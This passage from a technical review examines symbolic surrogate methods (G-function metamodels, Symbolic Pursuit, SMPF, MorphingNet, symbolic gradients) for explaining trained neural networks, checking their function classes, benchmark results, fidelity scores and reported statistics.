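The heart-disease formula that Alaa and van der Schaar use to introduce their method, x₁x₂(1 − x₂·exp(−x₁)), is also out of reach of the version they ran. With two inputs, the practical form is g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + g₁₂(x₁x₂). Differentiating with respect to both inputs removes g₁ and g₂. What remains is g₁₂′(u) + u·g₁₂″(u) with u = x₁x₂, which depends on the product alone. For the heart-disease formula the same derivative is

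1 − 2x₂(1 − x₁)·exp(−x₁).

This equals 1 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = ½ and 0.39 at x₁ = ½, x₂ = 1, although the product x₁x₂ is ½ at both points. Alaa and van der Schaar draw the formula as a diagram of the general form, with two outer functions and four inner ones, but their implementation has no such outer functions.

Abroshan and colleagues also say that Symbolic Pursuit cannot represent x₁x₂. Here they are wrong, because

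x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)/2)² − (((x₁ − x₂)/2)⁺)² − (((x₂ − x₁)/2)⁺)².

Each bracket is a weighted sum that Symbolic Pursuit allows. With two inputs and weights of 1 and ±1, the scaling factor ‖v‖√d is exactly 2. The square is a G-function in the second of the five configurations, with a = (3, 3, 3) and b = 2. The difference x₁ − x₂ needs two terms because the cut at zero removes one side of it. (A G-function at exactly zero has to mean its limiting value. Michos avoids the point by never letting the argument fall below 0.01, which would change each square by at most 0.0001.)

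Their underlying objection still holds, though. They say a reader of the fitted formula could tell that both inputs matter but not how the inputs interact, and three squared terms do hide a simple product. A fit might not even include all three terms. The best function of x₁ + x₂ alone already has an R² of 0.96 against x₁x₂ on evenly spread inputs, so a program that stopped there would report a model that depends only on the sum.

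Symbolic Pursuit cannot represent some functions exactly, such as exp(x₁x₂), however many terms it uses. With two inputs, a ridge function doesn't change at right angles to v, so its derivative in that direction is zero. Differentiating a sum of K ridge functions K times, once at right angles to each v, therefore gives zero. The same K differentiations turn exp(x₁x₂) into a polynomial of degree K times exp(x₁x₂), which isn't zero. Symbolic metamodeling represents exp(x₁x₂) with one term, but it cannot represent exp(x₁ + x₂), the kind of function in the Cox survival model, because the mixed derivative of exp(x₁ + x₂) depends on x₁ + x₂ and not on x₁x₂.

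| Target | Symbolic metamodeling, practical form | Symbolic Pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | one term | three terms |
| exp(x₁x₂) | one term | not exactly |
| exp(x₁ + x₂) | not exactly | one term |
| x₁x₂x₃ | not exactly | seven terms |
| x₁x₂(1 − x₂·exp(−x₁)) | not exactly | not exactly |

(The seven terms for x₁x₂x₃ come from cubes of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and of the three versions with one sign flipped.)

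The inability to represent some functions exactly is less of a limitation for Symbolic Pursuit than for symbolic metamodeling. Sums of exponentials of weighted sums are dense in the continuous functions, so with enough terms Symbolic Pursuit can approximate any continuous model as closely as desired. The practical form of symbolic metamodeling has a fixed number of terms and cannot exceed 0.973 on the triple product, however it is tuned.

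### Fitted parameters almost never give a named function

Abroshan and colleagues raise an objection to both methods that matters more than the representation limits. Most familiar functions are G-functions with special parameter values, but almost all parameter values give unfamiliar functions. Gradient descent stops wherever the error is lowest, which will almost never be at one of these special values.

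The configuration that contains the cosine has only two parameters, so the whole family can be written down. It consists of the functions

z^((b₁+b₂)/2) · J(2√z), where J is the Bessel function of order b₁ − b₂.

At b = (0, ½) and z = x²/4, this is a cosine. At b = (0, 0.45), it is (x/2)^0.45 times the Bessel function of order −0.45, which has a fairly similar graph but a formula few people know. Joseph Liouville proved in the nineteenth century that a Bessel function reduces to sines, cosines and powers only when its order is half an odd number. The values of b₁ and b₂ that give elementary functions therefore form parallel lines in the (b₁, b₂) plane. A numerical fit has essentially no chance of landing exactly on one of these lines, because they have no area.

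More parameters make this worse. Abroshan and colleagues ran Symbolic Pursuit on exp(−3x₁ + x₂) and got

0.98 · G(z), with m, n, p, q = 2, 1, 2, 3, a = (0.24, −0.06) and b = (0.16, −0.47, 0.43),

where z is the cut-off weighted sum. They could find no closed form for it. The program had picked the very configuration that contains the exponential. To reach a power times an exponential by cancelling, the fit would have needed a₁ to equal b₃, and a₂ to equal b₁ or b₂. Instead a₁ was 0.24 against 0.43, and a₂ was −0.06 against 0.16 and −0.47. A large configuration contains many named functions, but each one requires more coincidences than it would in a small configuration.

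Rounding the fitted parameters is sometimes enough to recover a familiar function. When Alaa and van der Schaar fitted a one-variable Bessel function of order 0, the fitted order was 0.0003, which rounds to zero. But when the target is a trained network, even a perfect optimiser would only find the G-function closest to it, and there is no reason to expect that function to have a name. In Crabbe and colleagues' worked example, a network that predicts wine quality, the formula had two terms, and neither appeared to have an expression in familiar functions.

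### The reviewers' doubts and the authors' replies

Both papers appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews and the authors' replies. One reviewer of Alaa and van der Schaar's paper could not see how combinations of Bessel functions would help most practitioners, and asked for a systematic way to trade simplicity against accuracy. The reviewer raised the score after the reply but kept some reservations. The conference's summary of the discussion also lists the argument for calling the models "interpretable" among the paper's main shortcomings. A year later, a reviewer of Crabbe and colleagues' paper asked them to define interpretability more precisely and, after their reply, still found the evidence for it insufficient.

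Alaa and van der Schaar replied that readability depends on the reader's field. For physicists, this is a fair defence of J₀, but it doesn't cover most of what the method returns, because no field has an intuition for a G-function with five fitted decimals. For other readers, they can restrict the class, which is the purpose of the check at the end of their algorithm. A restriction guarantees a readable result if the algorithm can enforce it. But unless the program also rounds, small random changes to the parameters will miss the named settings for the same reason gradient descent does, and the algorithm would then usually fall back on the polynomial.

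The fallback of projecting onto a simpler expression always works, but it defeats the purpose of using G-functions, since someone who is content with a polynomial can fit one directly. It can also greatly reduce accuracy. In one test by Abroshan and colleagues, on the sine of a product, replacing the G-functions of Symbolic Pursuit with polynomials lowered R² from 0.98 to 0.35.

They answered the request for a trade-off by saying that their program picks the smallest number of poles and zeros that fits the model well. This count is a poor guide to readability. In their own table of settings, the function x has four parameters and the cosine has two, the same number as a Bessel function of order −0.45.

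Another reviewer of Alaa and van der Schaar asked whether the method was limited to sums. They replied that it wasn't, because its general form nests functions, and that by Kolmogorov's theorem it could model any continuous function. Neither claim is true of the version they ran, which is a sum of functions of single inputs and of pairwise products. The theorem doesn't show that the general form can model any continuous function either, because it relies on one-variable functions that are generally not smooth, and a G-function is smooth between 0 and 1.

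Crabbe and colleagues concede that their formulas often involve unfamiliar functions, but argue that a reader can still work with them by using a Taylor expansion. This approximates a function near a chosen point with a constant, a linear part and, optionally, a quadratic part. In the wine example, they expanded both unnamed terms around one wine. The linear part gave the largest weights to alcohol, sulphates and pH. LIME, a widely used method that fits a linear model around a single input, also ranked those three highest, but two measures of sulphur dioxide were also important in its model. The quadratic coefficients were 0.0623 for one term and −0.0002 for the other, so nearly all the interaction between inputs came from the first.

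The expansion is useful, and it would also reveal the product hidden in the three squares above. But it describes the model only near one wine, while the appeal of a symbolic surrogate is that it describes the model everywhere. It also works for any smooth surrogate, whether or not the surrogate uses named functions, so it isn't a reason to choose G-functions. The expansion is most useful for networks built from max(0, x) units, like the default ones in the software library they used. These networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, but a smooth surrogate can show their overall curvature.

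In the reply that NeurIPS published with the later paper, Crabbe and colleagues also say that a person can realistically write down and manipulate their formulas, and that they need far fewer terms than symbolic metamodeling. Both points are true, since their surrogates had between one and five terms. However, counting the terms doesn't show what they are. Another reviewer asked them to report the chosen m, n, p and q, arguing that these numbers are the functional form the method has learned. The same reviewer asked whether one of their figures meant that several G-functions fit about equally well near the optimum, making it hard to tell which to select, and they confirmed that it did. If so, even a fit that produces a named function is weak evidence that the model computes that function.

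Crabbe and colleagues' most promising suggestion is to add a lasso penalty to the error to make poles and zeros cancel, which happens when an a and a b become equal. A lasso penalises the absolute size of chosen quantities and tends to push small ones to exactly zero rather than just shrinking them. This addresses the cause of the problem, because it favours the exact equalities that plain gradient descent misses. It could work well for the exponential, because after two cancellations the configuration that contains it reduces to a power of z times exp(−z), which is readable at any setting.

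The penalty would do less for other functions. The two-parameter configuration for the cosine has no a's to cancel, so the fit remains a Bessel function of arbitrary order. The configuration for log(1 + z) reduces after two cancellations to a constant times zᵇ(1 + z)ᶜ. That is easy to read but isn't a logarithm, so the penalty would favour a power law even when the model contains a log.

Later work has mostly returned to named functions. Abroshan and colleagues still used gradient descent for tuning, but applied it to their five simple families and used genetic programming to choose among them. Montazerin, Al Aawar and colleagues (2025) train a network called LIES, whose units each compute a logarithm, the identity, an exponential or a sine, and then prune it to a compact formula. The functions in such a formula all have names before fitting starts, but the formula may still be too long to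 read.

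## Tests on functions whose formula is known

In these tests, experimenters choose a formula and let a method query it as a black box. If the method doesn't recover the formula, checking whether the function class contains it usually shows whether the class or the search caused the failure, though experimenters seldom check this.

They also disagree about what counts as success. Abroshan and colleagues report R² and comment on the shape of the formula. Gupta counts a run as a success only if its result matches the target to within a root-mean-square error of one millionth. The looser standard allows formulas that would mislead a reader, as one of Abroshan and colleagues' own examples illustrates.

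### A genetic search over trees of named functions

Their method, SMPF (symbolic metamodeling using primitive functions), builds a tree with three layers: the inputs at the bottom, a few middle nodes above them, and a single output at the top. Every edge carries a function of one variable, and every node adds up what reaches it. With two inputs and one middle node, the formula is

g(x) = g_out( g₀(x₀) + g₁(x₁) ).

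Each of these functions belongs to one of five families:

- ax³ + bx² + cx + d
- a·exp(−bx)
- a·sin(bx + c)
- a·log(bx + c)
- ax/(bx² + cx + d)

In the two-variable test, the program starts with 20 random trees. It tunes the constants of each tree with 20 steps of gradient descent, keeps the four best trees, and replaces the other 16 with altered copies of those four. A mutation changes the family on an edge, and a crossover replaces a middle node and all its edges with a middle node and its edges from another surviving tree. The cycle runs at most 30 times.

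Abroshan and colleagues hid four functions of two inputs and compared SMPF with the two G-function methods and with gplearn, an ordinary symbolic regression program. The table gives R² against the hidden function. (Sinc is a sine wave divided by its argument.)

| Hidden function | SMPF | Symbolic metamodeling | Symbolic Pursuit | Symbolic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−3x₀ + x₁) | 0.996 | 0.273 | 0.958 | 0.658 |
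| sin(x₀x₁) | 0.962 | −2.039 | 0.978 | 0.988 |
| x₀x₁/(x₀² + x₁) | 0.895 | −5.461 | 0.878 | 0.256 |
| sinc(x₀² + x₁) | 0.952 | −0.263 | 0.937 | 0.886 |

SMPF scores best on three of the four functions, but its trees could match only the exponential exactly, because every tree in this test had a single middle node. Such a tree can produce sin(x₀x₁) only by writing the product as exp(log x₀ + log x₁). This requires the sine of an exponential as the outer function, which isn't in the five families. Sinc isn't in them either. The fraction cannot be written as one function of a sum g₀(x₀) + g₁(x₁), whatever functions are allowed. The mean squared error printed for SMPF's sine result, 0.012, would put R² near 0.7, so either that error or the printed R² is probably a misprint.

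The scores in the other columns also need careful interpretation. A single Symbolic Pursuit term can't match the exponential, because −3x₀ + x₁ changes sign inside the unit square and the method replaces negative values with zero. Symbolic regression could write the same target with six nodes, so it scored 0.658 either because exp was missing from its primitives or because its search failed. Symbolic metamodeling's negative score on sin(x₀x₁) is more likely due to failed optimisation than to its function class, since the method has a term for functions of x₀x₁.

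With more inputs, the results depend even more on the target. On exponentials of four, six and eight inputs, SMPF scored between 0.95 and 0.98, while Symbolic Pursuit scored between 0.43 and 0.65. On fractions, Symbolic Pursuit scored higher each time, for example 0.88 against 0.79 with four inputs. Symbolic Pursuit's score on the four-input exponential was −0.008 with the default random seed and 0.649 with another, so it is weak evidence about the function class. Abroshan and colleagues put the better score in their table.

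They also ran an easier test, which checks only whether a surrogate identifies the relevant inputs, so a surrogate can pass it with entirely the wrong functions. They trained networks on three synthetic datasets with ten inputs each, of which two, four or five mattered, and ranked the inputs by the coefficients of the surrogate's Taylor expansion. SMPF had the best median rank on the dataset with two relevant inputs. On the dataset with five, it did about as well as the other symbolic surrogates, and SHAP, a widely used method for scoring inputs, did better.

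### Swapping the primitives

In an appendix, Abroshan and colleagues repeated the four-function test with two other sets of families. The first set keeps the cubic, the exponential and the sine. The second keeps the cubic and adds an arctangent, a·arctan(bx + c), and a ratio of two linear functions, (ax + b)/(cx + d).

| Hidden function | All five families | Cubic, exponential, sine | Cubic, arctangent, ratio |
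|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−3x₀ + x₁) | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| sin(x₀x₁) | 0.962 | 0.947 | 0.840 |
| x₀x₁/(x₀² + x₁) | 0.895 | 0.762 | 0.790 |
| sinc(x₀² + x₁) | 0.952 | 0.991 | 0.876 |

They ran this test to show that their results do not depend much on the choice of primitives. As they notice, this doesn't really hold for the sine and the sinc, where the set without a sine scores 0.11 lower on both than the other three-family set. They also credit the ratio family with improving the result on the fraction. The evidence for this conflicts, because R² rose from 0.762 to 0.790 but the squared error doubled from 0.002 to 0.004.

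Even the set without an exponential reaches 0.980 on the exponential function by closely approximating it, just as a quadratic fitted to exp(z) does.

The smaller set with the sine also beats the full set of five families on the exponential and the sinc, even though the full set includes everything in the smaller one. The best formula in the larger class can't be worse, so the search must have missed it. With three edges, there are 125 combinations of five families but only 27 of three, and the program put the same effort into both searches.

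### The right outer function with the wrong ones inside

For exp(−3x₀ + x₁), SMPF returned

g(x) = 0.854·exp( −2.438·sin(1.371x₀ − 0.0318) + 0.684x₁/(0.016x₁² + 0.204x₁ + 0.426) ).

The recovered formula has the correct outer exponential, but it has a sine in place of 3x₀ and a fraction in place of x₁. Abroshan and colleagues nevertheless write that their method correctly identified the functional form. The function families can express both missing terms exactly. A cubic with only its linear term can give 3x₀, and the fraction becomes x₁ if 0.016 and 0.204 are set to zero and the other two constants are equal.

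At the corners of the unit square, the two formulas compare as follows.

| x₀, x₁ | Hidden formula | Returned formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1.000 | 0.923 |
| 0, 1 | 2.718 | 2.661 |
| 1, 0 | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| 1, 1 | 0.135 | 0.229 |

The returned value is about 70 percent too high at (1, 1) and about 60 percent too high at (1, 0). These errors barely lower R² because the values at both points are small, so the squared errors are tiny compared with the variance of the outputs. But if the output were a risk, a reader would probably care about a 70 percent overestimate.

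A reader of the returned formula would correctly conclude that the output is always positive, that x₀ lowers it and x₁ raises it, and that the two effects multiply. But they would misjudge how strong each effect is and where. In the hidden formula, a small increase in x₀ lowers the logarithm of the output at a rate of 3 everywhere. In the returned formula, the rate is 3.34 at x₀ = 0 and only 0.77 at x₀ = 1, so a reader would conclude that the effect of x₀ weakens as x₀ grows. The effect of x₁ also seems to weaken, from a rate of 1.61 to 0.67, but in the hidden formula it is 1 throughout. Past x₀ = 1.17, the sine changes direction and the returned formula's output starts to rise. At (2, 0), the returned formula gives 0.31 and the hidden one gives 0.0025.

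A version with three inputs went wrong in a similar way. The hidden formula was exp(−3x₀ + x₁ + x₂²), but the recovered exponent had 1.27·sin(0.97x₂ + 0.05) in place of x₂². Both terms rise by about 1 between x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1, but the square gets steeper over that range while the sine gets flatter, so the reader is misled about which way the term curves.

### A linear model as the hidden formula

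Crabbe and colleagues tested Symbolic Pursuit on a simpler target, the linear model β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃. They drew each coefficient at random between 1 and 10, rescaled the vector β to length 1, and estimated β at 30 random points with Symbolic Pursuit, LIME and SHAP. Over 100 repetitions, the error was 0.02 for Symbolic Pursuit and 0.66 for both LIME and SHAP.

The comparison is unfair to SHAP, which is designed to divide the gap between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs, not to estimate β. In a linear model with independent inputs, SHAP assigns xⱼ the value βⱼ(xⱼ − mean of xⱼ), because learning xⱼ changes the expected output by that amount whichever other inputs are already known. The mean here is ½, so an input equal to ½ gets zero however large its coefficient, and an input below ½ gets a negative value even though every coefficient is positive.

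The 0.66 is about what this mismatch would produce. If one rescales the SHAP values to length 1 and compares them directly with β, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the dot product of the two vectors. Reflecting a point through the centre of the cube flips the sign of all its SHAP values, so the dot products average to zero and the squared distance averages 2. Averaged over the three coordinates, as "mean squared error" suggests, this is 0.67. By default, LIME's standard software sorts inputs into bins and estimates the effect of falling into a bin. On a rising linear model, that effect also tends to be negative for low values and positive for high ones, which may be why LIME got the same score.

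The 0.02 shows that Symbolic Pursuit can fit a linear function, which one of its terms can represent exactly. Querying the model at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) would have worked just as well, since the three outputs are the function's coefficients.

### Tree structures that always or never succeed

Gupta used only targets that every competing method could express, which removed the usual ambiguity about whether a failure comes from the function class or the search. Each formula is a tree of eml operations, where eml(a, b) = exp(a) − ln(b), at most three levels deep. Each slot in the tree has adjustable weights over its possible entries. Gradient descent trains the weights for 6,000 steps, then 2,000 more steps push each slot towards a single choice, leaving an ordinary formula.

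Gupta compared three structures over more than 12,700 training runs. The table shows the percentage of runs that recovered the target exactly. In the first column, x can enter at every level but y only at the leaves. In the second, both can enter only at the leaves, and in the last, both can enter at the leaves or the root.

| Target | x at every level | Leaves only | Leaves and root |
|---|---|---|---|
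| eᵉ/(eʸ − ln x) | 100 | 17 | 0.4 |
| e − eˣ + ln y | 0 | 99.6 | 96 |
| e − ln(e − ln(eˣ − ln y)) | 0 | 39.5 | 0 |
| e − ln(e − ln(eʸ − ln x)) | 100 | not tested | 0 |

The structure with x at every level can express everything the leaves-only structure can, and more. It recovered eᵉ/(eʸ − ln x) in all 64 runs but e − eˣ + ln y in none of 64, and the leaves-only structure did much better on the second formula. The last two rows are the same formula with the input names swapped, and that change alone raised the richer structure's recovery rate from 0 to 100 percent.

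In a total of 3,776 attempts, no structure recovered a balanced tree, in which both inputs of the top operation are themselves full calculations. But only 21,612 eml trees of this depth exist with 1, x and y at the leaves, and they have no constants to tune, so a computer could try them all.

Gupta found that the richer structure succeeded when y received stronger training signals than x and failed when y received weaker ones. This correlation comes from a few targets, and three of the four predictions that Gupta made before the later experiments were wrong. The targets also had no noise, and every operation was one function minus another. These limitations don't weaken the counterexample, which shows that a richer class can make even a small formula unreachable for gradient descent.

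### Learning the shape first and naming it afterwards

G-functions have the problem that gradient descent almost never stops at parameters with a familiar name. Gao, Yi and Sun (2026), in *MorphingNet*, a preprint from October 2026, accept this during training and deal with the names at the end. Their network has units whose function changes continuously. One kind of unit computes

J(z) = (exp(q·L(z)) − 1)/q, with L(z) = ln(1 + βz)/β and q = α + iω,

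where z is a weighted sum of inputs and earlier results, and L(z) is simply z when β = 0. With β = 0 and ω = 0 the unit is an exponential. Making α zero instead gives sines and cosines, and leaving both nonzero gives an oscillation that grows or dies away. A nonzero β turns the unit into a power law, which becomes a logarithm as q approaches zero. The other kind of unit is a ratio of polynomials, P(z)/(1 + Q(z)²), whose denominator can never reach zero. The network can also multiply two quantities together.

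After training, the program prunes the network and picks the shortest formula whose error is close to the lowest. This formula is accurate but usually long, so the program tries to shorten it. It replaces a unit with a named function from a library, refits all the remaining constants together, and keeps the change only if the error stays within a fixed bound and the formula doesn't grow. It also merges terms and deletes unneeded ones. Unlike rounding a G-function's parameters, refitting lets the other constants adjust once a unit has become an exact sine.

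Gao and colleagues tested this on 138 trained formulas from 48 synthetic datasets.

| Hidden formula | In the library? | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| (a + bu)/(1 + cv²) | yes | 36 of 36 |
| exp(−a(u + 1))·sin(bv + c) | yes | 29 of 34 |
| sin u + vw | yes | 31 of 34 |
| erf(u) + c·J₀(v) | no | 0 of 34 |

Here u, v and w are weighted sums of a few inputs, and erf is the error function from statistics. When the library had the right functions, the method recovered 96 of 104 formulas. In one case it reduced 48 operations and 519 constants to 0.796·exp(z₂)·sin(z₁), where z₁ and z₂ are weighted sums of three inputs each, and dropped the roughly 45 irrelevant inputs. In five of the eight misses, the method kept a hyperbolic tangent where the true formula had an exponential.

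These recovery figures are much better than those in the earlier tests, but the targets suit the method. The targets depend on weighted sums, which every unit takes as its argument, and 1/(1 + cv²) is exactly the shape of a rational unit. When Gao and colleagues restricted each first-layer unit to one input instead of a weighted sum, the number of noise-free problems that reached the target accuracy fell from 24 of 40 to 16, and the median formula grew from 36 operations to 67. Several of the 138 formulas also come from the same dataset, so they aren't independent trials.

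The last row of the table had to be zero, because no rewrite can produce a function the library lacks. The formulas returned in those tests had 8 to 13 operations and relative errors below one millionth. A trained network's error on its own target is typically far larger, so on a real network no fidelity score would reveal that these formulas contain the wrong functions.

### Classifiers leave part of the formula undetermined

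In the tests so far, networks were trained on the hidden formula's outputs. In *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, Wetzel (2024) trained them on class labels instead. A formula g determines which of two classes each point belongs to, for example by whether x₁² + 2x₂² is above 1. A network can learn this task without computing g itself. It could compute g³, or any other increasing function of g, and adjust its threshold. A formula fitted to the network's output would have to describe that function as well as g, and the function may have no readable form.

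Wetzel therefore treats two functions as equivalent if each is an invertible transformation of the other. If f = φ(g), the chain rule gives

∇f(x) = φ′(g(x))·∇g(x).

The gradient ∇f lists how fast f changes with each input. Applying φ to f multiplies every entry in this list by the same number, which changes the gradient's length but keeps its direction, or reverses it if φ is decreasing. At the point (1, 1), the gradient of x₁² + 2x₂² is (2, 4), and the gradient of its cube is (54, 108), which points the same way.

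The method removes the network's last step, which converts the output into a probability, and computes the gradient at each data point where the predicted probability isn't close to 0 or 1. It scales every gradient to length 1. PySR's search engine then looks for a formula whose own scaled gradients match. The formula can use arithmetic, sine and exponential, and can have at most 30 nodes. This search doesn't recover the threshold, but that is a single number that one can fit afterwards.

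In the January 2024 version, Wetzel tried six boundaries with two to six inputs and 10,000 points each. The search recovered four of the formulas with the right structure and nearly the right constants. For instance, it found exp(x₁ − x₂) − πx₃ with 3.125 in place of π. For x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂² = 5 it returned −0.712x₁ + x₂, which Wetzel squares and rescales to x₁² + 2.81x₁x₂ + 1.97x₂². The printed formula would give a middle coefficient of −2.81, so its minus sign is probably a misprint. With a plus sign, the answer makes sense for positive inputs, where the true boundary is almost straight, but a reader would still mistake a slightly curved boundary for a line.

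The sixth boundary was

x₁x₂ / ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²) = 1,

and the search returned x₁x₂ − ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²). Wetzel counts this as a failure to learn the division and suggests that the search found a Taylor approximation. There is a simpler explanation. A ratio of positive quantities exceeds 1 exactly when the numerator minus the denominator exceeds 0, so the two formulas classify every point identically. They are not invertible transformations of each other, but their gradients are parallel everywhere on the boundary.

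So labels determine even less than Wetzel's equivalence allows. They fix the boundary, and any function with the right sign on each side of it is consistent with them. What the network computes away from the boundary comes from its architecture and training rather than from the labels. Wetzel raises a version of this as an open question, asking why a neuron should encode the concept far from the boundary, where the training signal is weak. If the network computes the returned difference, that difference may even be the correct explanation of the network. The test can't show whether it is, because it compares the result with the formula behind the labels.

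*Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients* (Patel and Wetzel, 2024) applies the same method to networks that learn to recognise related inputs. One such network receives two measurements, each a position and a velocity, and is trained to determine whether both come from the same trajectory of a particle. It can do this by computing a quantity that stays constant along a trajectory, such as the energy. Comparing whole trajectories gives a signal at every value of the energy, not just at one boundary.

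The search recovered all twelve test quantities up to sign and scale, including angular momentum and the determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix. The determinant took some extra work because the network learned the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) instead, until all the matrices were given the same trace. The scale can also make a correct formula hard to recognise. For one hidden energy, ½v² + ½x² + exp(x + 1), the search returned v² + x² + exp(x + 1.684). This is nearly double the hidden formula, because 2·exp(x + 1) is about exp(x + 1.693).

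## Tests of fidelity to trained models

A network trained on real data usually has no true formula to recover, so experimenters measure agreement instead. Comparing the model with the labels shows how well the model predicts, comparing the surrogate formula with the model gives fidelity, and comparing the surrogate with the labels shows how well it would predict if it replaced the model.

These scores are easy to mix up because they limit one another. Suppose a network's root-mean-square error against the labels is 10, and a surrogate differs from the network by at most 1 on the same measure. The surrogate's error against the labels must then lie between 9 and 11. Crabbe and colleagues make the same point in a footnote, saying that a close surrogate is about as accurate as the model, whether that accuracy is good or bad. But a formula that predicts the labels as well as the network does may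 still explain the network poorly, because two models that both have an error of 10 can differ from each other by as much as 20.

### Symbolic Pursuit on ten models

Crabbe and colleagues tested their sums of G-functions on five small datasets from the public UCI repository. The targets were red wine quality, yacht hull drag, Boston house prices, building energy needs and concrete strength. For each dataset, they trained a feed-forward network and a support vector machine (SVM), which predicts from a new input's similarity to stored training examples. Both used scikit-learn's default settings. They held back a fifth of the data for testing and repeated everything on five random splits. The table gives average R².

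| Dataset | Model type | Model against labels | Surrogate against model | Surrogate against labels | Terms in the five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | network | 0.179 | 0.964 | 0.179 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 1 |
| Yacht | network | 0.426 | 0.978 | 0.413 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 2 |
| Boston | network | 0.681 | 0.952 | 0.660 | 1, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| Energy | network | 0.926 | 0.988 | 0.918 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 2 |
| Concrete | network | 0.538 | 0.988 | 0.533 | 1, 2, 3, 2, 3 |
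| Wine | SVM | 0.331 | 0.904 | 0.301 | 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 |
| Yacht | SVM | 0.555 | 0.973 | 0.547 | 3, 1, 2, 2, 2 |
| Boston | SVM | 0.740 | 0.984 | 0.724 | 3, 3, 2, 1, 2 |
| Energy | SVM | 0.928 | 0.985 | 0.913 | 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 |
| Concrete | SVM | 0.676 | 0.971 | 0.623 | 3, 5, 3, 1, 5 |

Fidelity is above 0.95 in nine of the ten cases, and 48 of the 50 formulas have at most three terms. These are good results for such short sums. But the Wine network explains only 18 percent of the variance in wine quality, roughly half of what ordinary linear regression explains on the same data. A formula that matches this network closely therefore describes a model that has learned very little about wine.

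Several of the other networks are weak too, perhaps because the default settings stop training early. When Abroshan and colleagues trained a Yacht network with the same defaults, it scored 0.703 instead of 0.426. An undertrained network may well compute a simpler function than a good one and so be easier to imitate.

The main text also gives no linear baseline, so the scores alone can't show how much of the fidelity comes from the richer function class. This is a serious omission because 15 of the 50 formulas have a single term, and the simplest single term is a straight line. Eshbaugh's linear surrogate reached 0.92 on his insurance network. If a linear formula reached 0.95 on the Wine network, the G-function would have added almost nothing.

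Counting terms also understates the length of the formulas. The Boston data have thirteen inputs, so a three-term formula contains 39 input weights plus the parameters of the G-functions.

### What readable primitives cost

Abroshan and colleagues repeated the test on the Yacht and Energy datasets with their method, SMPF, which builds small trees from five families of named functions. They also ran Symbolic Pursuit on the same data, so the fidelity results in the table show roughly how much fidelity is lost for readability.

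| Model | SMPF | Symbolic Pursuit | Ordinary symbolic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht network | 0.993 | 0.978 | not reported |
| Yacht SVM | 0.967 | 0.974 | not reported |
| Energy network | 0.970 | 0.996 | 0.933 |
| Energy SVM | 0.962 | 0.978 | 0.935 |

On the Yacht network, the named functions cost nothing in fidelity and were faster to fit. SMPF took 45 minutes on a personal computer, while Symbolic Pursuit took 215 because it has to keep evaluating slow G-functions. On the Energy network, the share of variance that the formula misses rose from 0.4 percent with G-functions to 3 percent with SMPF and 6.7 percent with ordinary symbolic regression. (The last figure is shaky, since that method's score varied by 0.067 across the splits.)

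So using SMPF lowers R² by at most a few hundredths, which seems a small loss for a formula whose parts all have names. But this result comes from only two datasets, and Abroshan and colleagues don't print the formulas they obtained on them. A tree of named functions can still be long, and their test on a hidden exponential showed that a formula can score high while using the wrong functions.

Abroshan and colleagues also refitted the networks with two smaller sets of primitives. With a cubic, an exponential and a sine, fidelity was 0.992 on the Yacht network and 0.982 on the Energy network. With a cubic, an arctangent and a ratio of linear functions, it was 0.989 and 0.973. These scores are close to those of the full set, and both Energy scores are slightly higher. High fidelity is therefore almost no evidence that the network resembles the particular functions in a formula, such as a sine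 or an arctangent.

On the Yacht data, the SMPF formula predicted the labels better than the SVM it approximates, with an R² of 0.829 against 0.781. Abroshan and colleagues suggest that the SVM overfits and the formula does not. The difference is within the variation between splits. If it is real, the formula is the better predictor but an incomplete explanation of the SVM, because it leaves out some of the SVM's mistakes.

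### Smoothing the network first

Instead of enlarging the function class to suit the network, one can train the network to suit the class. Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026), in *Teaching the Teacher*, argue that ordinary networks learn "spiky" functions, which short formulas can't follow. They add a penalty during training and compare two versions of it:

- mean squared error + λ · (average of ‖∇f(x)‖² over the training inputs)
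- mean squared error + λ · (sum of ‖W‖ over the layers)

The first uses the gradient ∇f to penalise steep slopes at the training inputs. The second, called the Lipschitz penalty, acts everywhere. ‖W‖ is the most that a layer's weight matrix W can stretch an input, and the product of these values across all layers is an upper limit on how steep the network can be. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

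They tested both on 20 public regression datasets, with 50 trials each. The networks had two hidden layers of 100 units. The symbolic regression program gplearn then fitted formulas to the networks' outputs using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so the function class was ratios of polynomials.

The slope penalty raised the formula's average R² on all 20 datasets. The median gain was 0.028, but the mean was higher, at about 0.059 (the paper's text gives 0.053), because three datasets gained more than 0.2 each, including FIFA, where R² rose from 0.11 to 0.33. The Lipschitz penalty helped somewhat less, with a mean gain of about 0.04.

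These gains may be overstated. Dhar and colleagues tried eight values of λ for each penalty and kept the one that did best on the training data. The ordinary network has no λ to vary, so it seems to have had only one attempt. Genetic programming is noisy enough that the best of eight attempts can beat a single one even if the penalty does nothing. Their p-value of 4.77 × 10⁻⁷ is also impossible for 20 datasets, since the smallest value the test can return is 1/2²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. The improvement on every dataset is still striking, but a fair test would give the ordinary network eight attempts too.

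They also never state whether they computed the formula's R² against the network's outputs or against the labels. They describe it as predictive accuracy, which suggests the labels. If so, the gains don't measure fidelity to the network.

For two datasets, they report how accurate the networks themselves were, along with formulas that gplearn fitted directly to the labels.

| R² against labels | Ordinary network | Slope penalty, λ = 0.3 | Formula fitted directly |
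|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.771 | 0.559 | 0.427 |
| Concrete strength | 0.843 | 0.621 | 0.097 |

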